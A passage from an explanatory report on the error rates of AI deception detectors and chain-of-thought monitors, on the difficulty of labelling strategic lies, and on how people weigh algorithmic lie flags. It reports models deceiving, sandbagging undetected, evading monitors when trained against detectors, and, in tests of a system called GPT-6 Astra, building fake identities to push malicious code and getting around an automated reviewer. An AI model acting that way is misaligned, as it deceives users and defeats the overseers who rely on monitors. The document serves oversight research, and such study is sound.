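and solving for r gives the formula. The share of phones that are sound doesn't appear in it, because sound phones do not affect the score.

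The gap between the score and the truth is widest for a seller who lies often but not always. With a detection rate γ of 30 percent, the gap is largest when the seller lies about 65 percent of the faulty phones. That seller scores 65 percent for honesty but is honest about only 35 percent of them. When a seller rarely lies, buyers see only about a fraction γ of the lies.

A buyer who knows γ can recover the lying rate from the score:

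u = (1 − r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r)

With a score of 93 percent and a detection rate of 30 percent, this correction gives the right figure, 20 percent. Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare buyers who make the correction with buyers who take the score at face value. In their base case, 30 percent of the phones are sound, people detect 30 percent of the lies, and the share of buyers who accept a claim equals the probability they assign to it being true.

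If the seller has 1,000 phones, 300 of them sound, and buyers take its score at face value, it does best by lying about 350 of the 700 faulty phones. It therefore calls 650 phones sound, and its score settles at 77 percent. Buyers conclude that it lies about only 23 percent of its faulty phones. They estimate that a phone it calls sound has a 65 percent chance of being sound, and they buy about 422 of the 650.

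Buyers who correct for missed lies infer the true lying rate of 50 percent from the same score. They put the chance that a phone offered as sound is sound at 300 in 650, or 46 percent, and buy 300 phones. An honest seller would also sell 300, because buyers would believe all its claims. Each extra lie lets the seller offer one more phone as sound, but it lowers buyers' confidence in all such offers just enough to cancel the gain.

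The cancellation is exact only in the base case. If buyers stand to gain more from a sound phone than they would lose from a faulty one, the seller does best by always lying, and if they stand to lose more, by never lying. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score adjusts slowly, no policy, including building up trust and then exploiting it, can beat the better of those two extremes against buyers who correct for the missing lies. The seller's entire gain from managing its score, 41 percent in the base case, comes from buyers who don't make that correction.

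The paper assumes that some buyers read scores at face value and works out what this costs them, so it is not evidence that people make the error. Its record also contains no false alarms. An AI monitor's log would differ on that point, and it might count every unflagged output as honest. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 100 outputs, and the monitor flags 30 percent of the lies and 5 percent of the honest outputs. It flags ten outputs in all, so the log suggests that the model is honest 90 percent of the time. If f is the share of outputs flagged, an overseer who knows both error rates can recover the lying rate from

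u = (f − α) / (β − α)

which here is 5/25, or 20 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 17.5 percent, the uncorrected log would show the true figure of 80 percent honest, but only by luck, since 14 of its 20 flags would be wrong.

### A receiver who allows for the bias

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a fully rational receiver, whom a predictable bias cannot mislead. The sender, who might be a manager reporting to investors, wants the receiver's estimate of some quantity to be high. The sender faces a penalty for lying, which grows with the distance between the report and what a literal use of the language would require, and a penalty for deception, which grows with the distance between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own. The language is imperfect, so even a literally true report contains some noise.

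In equilibrium, the receiver subtracts the average exaggeration B from the report and multiplies the result by a weight k, which reflects how informative reports are. If the noise in the language averages zero, B is k/c, where c is now the strength of the penalty for lying. The table gives the results when c is 1, the sender knows the quantity exactly, and both the quantity and the noise have a variance of 1.

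| Strength of the penalty for deception | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1% |

A stronger penalty for deception makes the sender exaggerate more, but the receiver also learns more. The sender filters out more of the noise to avoid misleading the receiver. The receiver then gives reports more weight, which makes exaggeration more tempting. But the receiver expects the exaggeration and subtracts it, so on average it doesn't affect the estimate. If the sender unexpectedly gave a literal report, the receiver would still subtract the usual amount and be misled.

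How badly a sender's bias misleads receivers depends less on its size than on whether they know its size. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that even if the receiver starts by taking every report literally, the two sides reach the equilibrium if each repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's last strategy. A phone buyer who trusts the posted score can't learn the size of the bias this way, because the score leaves out the lies that would reveal it.

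Correcting for a bias also works better for numbers than for yes-or-no claims. An investor can subtract a predictable exaggeration from every report. A phone buyer who knows that the seller lies about half of its faulty phones has the right belief on average but still cannot tell which phones are faulty.

### Bias in model judges and simulated users

Receivers may be AI models, such as a judge that reviews another model's answers, and they can also be biased. Markowitz and Levine had four language models apply seven theories of deception to people's statements. The choice of theory explained 11 percent of the variance in whether the models judged a statement true, but only 0.3 percent of the variance in whether they were right. The researchers conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding without good evidence, but little help in telling lies from truths.

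Similar accuracy does not prove similar ability, however. The two judges in the earlier illustration were both right 54.6 percent of the time, but one believed 88.1 percent of statements and the other 32.2 percent. The first judge's d′ would be about 0.5 and criterion about 1.2, while the second's would be about 0.3 and −0.5. Both would be weak judges, but the more trusting one would be better at telling lies from truths.

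Averages may also hide differences between kinds of statement. In one set of interviews with students who denied cheating, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 73 percent depending on the theory. If half the students were lying, bias alone would have left accuracy near 50 percent, so the theories must have changed the ability to tell lies from truths. If most were honest, bias could explain much of the range. Separate accuracy figures for truths and lies would show which explanation is right.

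Triggers don't always work on models. Markowitz and Levine describe an earlier study by Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were almost perfectly truth-biased even with a prompt designed to make them suspicious. They remained substantially truth-biased when the prompt gave the true share of lies, which does not fit the idea that they were making an educated guess. All three models are now old, and in Markowitz and Levine's 2025 experiments a later model was lie-biased when shown interviews about cheating.

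Trust can also change how often a receiver detects lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose employers gained by denying customers what they were owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the agent knew the correct answer. The customer, another AI model, started with low, medium or high trust in the agent. It could always look up the record and the policy, but the more it trusted the agent, the less likely it was to do so.

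The main comparison covers the 11 models that lied often enough to measure. They lied in about 38 percent of cases when they had only an incentive, and in about 91 percent when they had instructions to lie, whatever the customer's initial trust. Moving from low to high trust changed what happened to the lies:

| | Low initial trust | High initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lies detected, incentive only | 72% | 32% |
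| Lies detected, instructed | 95% | 57% |
| Lies that succeeded, incentive only | 18% | 58% |
| Lies that succeeded, instructed | 5% | 43% |

The researchers designed the customer to check less when it trusted more, so the direction of the change follows from the design. They warn against treating the results as estimates of human trust. But the experiment shows how large the effect can be when the agent's lying rate stays the same and only the customer's checking varies.

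Arcaklioglu and Eksin also consider a detection rate that depends on trust, but theirs rises with trust. If buyers discover faults only after buying, trusting buyers buy more phones and so detect more lies. Which effect is stronger for AI users would depend on whether they find errors by using an answer or by checking it first. If trust mainly reduces checking, it can persist because users detect fewer lies. Suppose an agent lies 38 percent of the time and its score follows the phone seller's formula. The score would settle at 69 percent with a detection rate of 72 percent, and at 84 percent with a detection rate of 32 percent. The agent tells the truth 62 percent of the time in both cases, but the customer who checks less sees a better record and so has less reason to start checking.

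## The view that the error rates of AI deception detectors are not yet known

The corrections in the previous section all depend on measured rates. Phone buyers can work out how often the seller lies only if they know how often people detect its lies, and an overseer can correct a monitor's log only if they know both of the monitor's error rates. The fourth view holds that nobody yet knows these rates for AI deception. Researchers have published many hit rates and false-alarm rates, but most come from models told or trained to lie. To apply Bayes' rule, an overseer needs the rates for the model in use and for the lies that worry them.

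Deception detectors may work even if their error rates are not yet known. A probe might be excellent at catching a model with a hidden plan, but a researcher needs outputs known to be deceptive to measure its hit rate, and outputs known to be honest to measure its false-alarm rate.

### Why deceptive examples are hard to label

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the fullest case for this view, but only for strategic deception. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery from a model's behaviour and train it away, but a model that plans to deceive may also plan to evade the measurement.

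A model's habits can look like deliberate deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, while a second copy decided each case from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learnt to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its bias on purpose, or it may have picked up a harsher tone for some applicants without any aim. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation to be right, but until someone finds out, we can't tell whether a flag on those summaries is correct or a false alarm.

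To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its reader and see whether its behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learnt that whining opens the door.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is deceptive. One prompt in MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and must answer the President's questions after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they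 would expect such prompts in real use, most found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher or an engineer had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise, whereas a simple instruction to stop role-playing almost always made a model drop a MASK character. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was an honest error, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it.

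Biologists face similar problems, but they can assume that an animal wants food, safety and a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Researchers studying a language model are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in a chat the model only produces words. If it contradicts itself, the contradiction doesn't show which statement it believed.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient. One is to look for any statement the model believes is false, whether or not it means to deceive. Such statements are much easier to produce in a laboratory, but the label still depends on the model's beliefs, and it is unclear whether a character's lines in a story should count.

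Another way to label lies is to use the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But every lie the model tells without writing about it then counts as honest. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and writes about its intention to mislead in 60 cases. A detector that reacted only to written intentions would have a perfect hit rate on this test but catch only 60 percent of the lies. Smith and colleagues accept that current models struggle to carry out a complicated deception without written reasoning, but they doubt that this will last.

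Researchers can also train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. They can try to instil the belief by training the model on many invented documents that treat a claim as true. This sometimes fails, especially if the claim is implausible, and researchers can only check whether it worked by questioning the model as they would any other. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, its answers don't reliably show whether it holds it.

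Real use offers better evidence in one respect, because an agent's actions, such as editing files or running programs, can contradict what it says. But real cases also have more possible explanations, and in November 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer possible case of strategic deception. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust before offering them malicious code. This behavior is hard to explain as a reflex, but the institute had simulated the whole environment. Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so it may not have thought it was deceiving anyone real.

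The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test whether they will, and that an overseer would need evidence before doing anything as disruptive as pausing a deployment because of a flag. They don't predict that the detectors will fail.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK institute add that any test of this kind is circular. To prove that a model lied, researchers must show that it believed the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore leave out lies that no available method can expose, so published hit rates are probably too high. For example, if half of a model's lies leave traces that researchers can find, and a detector catches 80 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest, its measured hit rate will be 80 percent even though it catches only 50 percent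 of all the model's lies.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues' June 2026 study is the broadest attempt so far to build better examples. Its first part covers prompted lies. The researchers collected trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They tested 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, and ran four detectors: the judge that reads the chain of thought, a standard probe on the answer, a probe on the reply to "did you lie?", and the classifier based on 50 unrelated questions. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

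For the second part, they trained 13 test models from two versions of Qwen, each with a hidden behaviour that it reasoned about privately and denied when asked. Some were trained to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to claim not to know. To check whether the models held these beliefs, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on the newer Qwen acted on the intended belief in 78 percent of these tasks, and those built on the older one in 60 percent. In a survey of seven earlier families of test models, Cooney and colleagues had found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

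The table gives median results for the three detectors that use activations or log-probabilities. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest answers that the detector leaves unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
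| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, down from 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models. Cooney and colleagues warn that the 0.82 is partly an artefact of how they filtered the test models' answers. They removed any answer whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads the chain of thought. The judge also depends on having such reasoning to read. It scored 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

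Some of the drop comes from the kind of lie and some from the training. When a prompt made an ordinary Qwen model hide the user's gender, the probe on the answer and the method using unrelated questions were both already close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, so training seems to have caused its decline.

The choice of threshold also lowered accuracy. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with a well-placed threshold. The probe on the answer reached only 0.52, barely better than chance, though it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies to general instructions, and that setting worked poorly on the trained models.

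Balanced accuracy is no substitute for the two error rates, either. A balanced accuracy of 0.82 means only that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 64 percentage points. If one output in ten is a lie, 88 percent of flags are right when the hit rate is 65 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but only 32 percent are right when those rates are 84 and 20 percent.

The study's test models learnt to lie from transcripts of models acting under a prompt, and lies that arise in ordinary training could be easier or harder to detect. The researchers also did not train any model to evade the detectors. Such training would presumably make detection harder.

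### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

In an August 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether detectors work on kinds of lies they were not trained on. They collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families in 12 settings, such as pressure to protect a client's reputation or to hide skill at chess. They then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts as honest or not, using half of the lie types and holding back the rest.

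On the lie types used in training, the detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other lie types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than the same model scored when asked without training. More varied training data did not help. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging, although training on one false claim of inability helped them catch another. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learnt the surface features of each setting.

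The signal detection model used earlier for human receivers gives a rough idea of what this drop means for a reader's belief. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

and the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of α is

β = Φ(d′ − z(1 − α))

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a share. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, z(1 − α) is 1.64. An AUROC of 0.95 gives a d′ of 2.33, and so a hit rate of Φ(0.68), or about 75 percent. The table compares this with an AUROC of 0.72, for outputs of which one in ten is a lie.

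| AUROC | Hit rate | Chance that a flagged output is a lie | Chance that an unflagged output is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 63% | 2.8% |
| 0.72 | 21% | 31% | 8.5% |

On unfamiliar lies, a flag still triples the chance that the output is a lie, but the absence of a flag barely lowers it. An overseer who didn't know about the drop would also underestimate how often the model lies. In 1,000 outputs with 100 lies, the weaker detector flags about 21 lies and 45 honest outputs, or 66 in all. If the overseer applied the formula for correcting a monitor's log and assumed a hit rate of 75 percent, they would estimate that about 2 percent of the outputs were lies instead of 10 percent. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the false-alarm rate may change as well, so the true error could be larger or smaller.

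In a much more encouraging result from Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training as a detector. On the same assumptions, it would catch 90 to 95 percent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. However, the labels came from another language model, GPT-5, so the score may partly measure agreement between the two models on what counts as a lie.

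Those labels are not very reliable. The researchers first labelled answers using simple signs, such as a change of answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed, including 46 percent of those for one kind of flattery. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples.

Liars' Bench, a test set that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, had already pointed to both problems. It includes lies that models were prompted to tell and lies that models were trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that standard probes and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many of its settings. One setting presses models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for one set of responses, it disagreed with the key on 13 percent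 of the responses marked honest and 34 percent of those marked as lies. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the hazardous-subjects setting on a Gemma model, which often gave the wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so on purpose.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. If 34 percent of the answers labeled as lies were honest, and 13 percent of those labeled honest were lies, a detector that never made a mistake would appear to catch 66 percent of lies and wrongly flag 13 percent of honest answers. Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is, if it makes the same mistakes as the people or models who applied the labels. Both the near-chance and the near-perfect results are therefore weaker evidence of how well detectors work than they seem.

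### Detectors used in training

Using a detector in training may change the error rates that made it attractive. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small Llama models in a set-up much like the training pipeline described earlier. In their set-up, an undetected lie earned a higher reward than the truth.

Training made the models mostly honest when the detector caught a large share of the lies, or when the training method kept them close to an honest starting version. The models also deceived less when they learned from a fixed set of answers than when they tried out their own. With a less sensitive detector and more freedom to explore, the models kept deceiving and the detector seldom flagged them. A hit rate measured before such training would then be almost useless for judging the finished model.

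In *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of Cundy and Gleave's work, the research nonprofit FAR.AI advises developers to train only with detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies. Cundy and Gleave could measure this rate because they counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation. A developer worried about a model's hidden aims has no such facts to check against. The advice is sensible, but nobody can yet tell whether a detector meets the 90 percent threshold for lies about hidden aims, which matter most.

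### What developers publish

Developers have begun to publish measurements of their own monitors. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures the recall, or hit rate, of three monitors. One reads only the reasoning, one reads only actions and outputs, and one reads everything. OpenAI runs the last type on the released model.

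OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the system card as saying that monitorability was "significantly lower" at most output lengths, even for the monitor that reads everything. Forkast, a less established source, reports that the hit rate of the monitor that reads only Astra's reasoning fell below 11 percent when the prompt told Astra to avoid detection.

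OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The low hit rates may therefore not apply to ordinary use. But a scheming model would have its own reasons to evade monitors, so for strategic deception, hit rates from these tests may be more relevant than those from ordinary use.

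The change also shows how quickly a measured rate can go out of date. In an earlier post, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning. That weakens the case for taking labels from the chain of thought, because that case assumed models needed to write out complicated plans.

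OpenAI also counts flags from a monitor. In a simulated environment, it had each model redo 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously run, and the monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

Such counts put an upper bound on the false-alarm rate but not on the hit rate. Even if all 34 flags were wrong, which staff could check by reading them, the monitor would have wrongly flagged only about 0.06 percent of the tasks. To learn the hit rate, staff would have to find any misbehaviour the monitor missed among the other 54,184 tasks. With so few false alarms, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1 − β, where β is the hit rate. The odds fall tenfold if the monitor catches 90 percent of cases but barely change if it catches 10 percent.

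The fall from 73 flags to 34 is ambiguous for the same reason. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitor caught about half as much. The second possibility is serious because the monitor judged the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Other tests make some real improvement likely. When an automated reviewer had blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of runs and Astra never did. But the flag counts can't show how large the improvement is, and OpenAI advises readers to weigh its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring.

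Grade 4, the highest, is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, so it is the closest to strategic deception. OpenAI reports that only false alarms and artificial tests have ever triggered it. The monitor is therefore not known to have caught a real case, and its hit rate for such plans is based on artificial ones, as Smith and colleagues' argument would predict.

### Ranking outputs when the rates are unknown

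An overseer who reviews the highest-scoring outputs can benefit from a detector without choosing a threshold or knowing either error rate or the base rate of lies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are lies and the overseer has time to check 50. A random sample of 50 would contain about five lies. If the detector has an AUROC of 0.72 and its scores follow the same bell curves as before, the 50 highest-scoring outputs will contain about 17.

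Cooney and colleagues call this kind of use the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A detector can contribute to a wider audit even if it only picks up something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Based on their results, they consider this hope plausible. The "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 percent chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", and they judge this well out of reach.

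Ranking outputs by score works only if lies tend to score higher than honest outputs. The probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.13 on one kind of lie, so an overseer who reviewed its highest-scoring outputs would have found fewer lies than by choosing at random. The overseer could not detect this problem from those outputs alone, because an honest model would also have few lies among its highest scores.

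The remedy is to check a random sample of outputs as well. If the overseer can establish which are false, the sample gives an estimate of the base rate and, with enough cases, of both error rates. This works for a company's accounts, where someone can look up the figures. It works badly when falsehood is rare, because if one output in 10,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain no deceptive outputs. It works worst for strategic deception, where even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell a lie from an honest error. So the fourth view applies fully to lies about a model's own aims, and much less to false statements that anyone can check.

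A receiver who is uncertain about a detector's error rates can still estimate the chance that a flagged output is a lie. If the receiver thinks the hit rate is equally likely to be 75 percent or 21 percent, they can use the average, 48 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and one lie in ten outputs, a flagged output then has about a 52 percent chance of being a lie. Given those beliefs, this is correct for a single output. Relying on it for thousands of outputs is much riskier, because the same hit rate, high or low, applies to all of them and the errors will not average out. The receiver also has to judge how likely the detector is to be bad at catching kinds of lies that no one has yet been able to test.

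## Do people follow flags too readily or too little?

Knowing a detector's error rates does little to help people who give its flags too much or too little weight. Some researchers worry that people will accept a detector's accusations without thinking, and others that people will ignore a detector that is more accurate than they are. Experiments support both worries, but most use detectors that judge people's statements or news stories, and only one described here had participants check an AI system's answers against a source.

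### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for evidence. This bias can be strong. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) reviews a 1999 experiment on legal advice in which 79 percent of participants agreed with an expert system that was wrong.

 

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than a person's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. A 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues describe, is consistent with this tendency. An algorithm told true statements from lies with 69 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

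Neither tendency is universal. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, review studies in which people gave algorithms less weight than human advisers, and others in which they gave them more. Aversion to algorithms is stronger in tasks that seem subjective and weaker when users can make small changes to the advice. In one experiment, however, people with more say over the final decision relied too much on a poor algorithm. Fu and Hanaki also cite a 2025 synthesis by Passi and colleagues, which draws on more than 120 studies of AI mistakes and overreliance.

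Aversion and under-use are easy to confuse. Aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than a human adviser's, while under-use means giving it less weight than its error rates warrant. In an experiment by Fu and Hanaki, students estimated how much of a news article was written by a person and how much by an AI model. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or a fellow student and could revise their own. They moved further towards GPT-4's estimates than towards fellow students', so they were not averse to the algorithm, but they could still have moved too little or too far. Their accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it.

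The lie-detection experiments below, by contrast, allow a comparison with the detector's error rates, but none included a human adviser. So participants who ignored a flag may have distrusted algorithms or preferred their own opinion to anyone else's.

### Who asks for the verdict

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They paid 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained Google's language model BERT to tell the two apart. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies, and earned 50p for a correct verdict. An accusation could cost the statement's writer a £2 bonus.

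The algorithm was right 67 percent of the time. It flagged 81 percent of the lies and 47 percent of the truths, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. A flag raised the chance of a lie from 50 to 63 percent, and the absence of a flag lowered it to 27 percent.

The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw the algorithm's verdict. The other two could ask for the verdict for 5p, but only one of these groups received it. The table splits these last two groups by whether the judges asked.

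| Judges | Number | Accused after a flag | Accused after no flag | Accused overall | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 510 | – | – | 19% | 46% |
| Always saw the verdict | 510 | 40% | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Bought the verdict | 160 | 85% | 6% | 58% | 58% |
| Could have bought it but did not | 350 | – | – | 20% | 47% |
| Asked but did not receive it | 164 | – | – | 28% | 49% |
| Did not ask, and would not have received it | 346 | – | – | 21% | 48% |

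Judges without the algorithm did no better than chance, so a judge who cared only about the 50p should have followed the algorithm every time. By that standard, the judges who always saw the verdict used it far too little, accusing only 40 percent of the people whose statements it flagged. The buyers came much closer, accusing 85 percent.

The two figures may describe the same mixture of people. Suppose that 31 percent of judges are willing to ask for the algorithm's verdict and follow 85 percent of flags, while the other 69 percent ignore the algorithm and make an accusation for 20 percent of statements. Together they would make an accusation for 40 percent of flagged statements, the same rate as judges who always saw the verdict. For unflagged statements, the mixture gives 15 percent, close to the observed 13 percent. From a similar calculation of overall accusation rates, von Schenk and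 colleagues conclude that people who would not have asked for the verdict disregarded it completely.

The people who asked for the verdict may have been more suspicious, but not by nearly enough to explain the 85 percent. Those who asked and did not receive it accused 28 percent of authors, compared with 21 percent among those who did not ask, and that difference could be due to chance. Paying might also make people feel committed to what they bought, as the researchers acknowledge. But there is little need to assume such an effect, because the mixture reproduces the 40 percent if willing judges would follow free verdicts as often as paid ones.

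The verdict was worth buying, since it cost 5p and raised a judge's chance of being right from about 50 to 67 percent, a gain worth about 8p on average. But the judges didn't know the algorithm's accuracy, and they bought the verdict more often if they believed the algorithm outperformed people or seldom made false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation had no detectable effect. Because so few bought the verdict, accuracy across the whole group that could buy it was only 51 percent. Showing the verdict to everyone raised accuracy more, even though most people seem to have ignored it.

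### When the flag arrives

People also give a flag more weight if they see it before forming an opinion. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk briefly and then each secretly choose to split or steal a prize. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The average prize was over £13,000. Contestants almost always said they would split, but 46 percent stole.

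An algorithm correctly predicted 65.6 percent of contestants' choices to split or steal, using their faces, voices and words, along with details such as age and the size of the prize. Viewers correctly predicted 53.5 percent. In the main experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on four of the clips, one group before watching and the other after. The labels marked two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. No participant learned how accurate the labels were.

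The table compares viewers' estimates with how often contestants stole when the algorithm made such predictions about clips outside its training data.

| Label | Actual rate of stealing | No label shown | Label before the clip | Label after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely to steal | 64% | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Very likely to split | 21% | 37% | 27% | 36% |

Viewers could barely predict the choices on their own, so the actual rates are a fair guide to what they should have believed. Viewers who saw the labels first formed beliefs close to those rates, but viewers who saw them afterwards changed their beliefs much too little. Early labels also raised the share of correct predictions about supposed stealers from 41 to 61 percent. Late labels raised it only to 47 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

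The good match for early labels was partly luck. When asked, these viewers guessed that a label predicting stealing was right about 60 percent of the time and one predicting splitting about 62 percent. These guesses were too low, but the viewers' estimates for the labelled clips were more extreme than the guesses justified, so the two errors largely cancelled out. If the algorithm had been less accurate, the same reaction would have been over-trust.

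Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. People who read "very likely to steal" before watching a clip look for signs of greed, while those who watch first check the label against their own impression. Participants' accounts fit this explanation. Seventy-one percent of those who saw the labels first said they followed the algorithm or combined it with their own view, compared with 35 percent of those who saw them afterwards. Both groups spent about the same time on each clip, so the early labels do not seem to have worked by saving effort.

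Their review of 13 earlier studies shows the same pattern. Advice affected decisions in all nine studies that gave it before people formed a judgement, but had little or no effect in the four that gave it afterwards. The studies cover tasks as different as reading medical scans and choosing restaurants to inspect, though, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

A later flag is sometimes better. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study in which physicians performed best when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis. An early suggestion might displace physicians' expertise, but *Golden Balls* viewers had almost none. People also sometimes follow late advice. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, judges in the weekend-plans experiment bought the verdict after seeing the statement and still followed most flags.

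### Reluctance to accuse

People may resist a flag because accepting it means calling someone a liar. Among the judges who always saw the algorithm's verdict, 87 percent accepted a verdict of truth but only 40 percent accepted a verdict of deception. Verdicts of truth were right 73 percent of the time and verdicts of deception 63 percent, so some of this difference was justified, but both were worth following for a judge interested only in the 50p.

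A judge who cared about the author might reasonably have ignored the flags. After a flag, the odds of a lie were 1.7 to 1. By the cost rule given earlier, a judge should not accuse on those odds if a false accusation is more than 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie. Following 40 percent of flags is therefore too little if only the judge's earnings count, but may be too much if the author's loss also counts.

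Loconte and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without telling participants about any harm to the accused. Their 373 participants each judged ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, with the help of a fictitious algorithm that was right 54 percent of the time for some participants and 89 percent for others. The algorithm showed each verdict as a position on a slider, with greater confidence closer to the ends, and participants answered on an identical slider.

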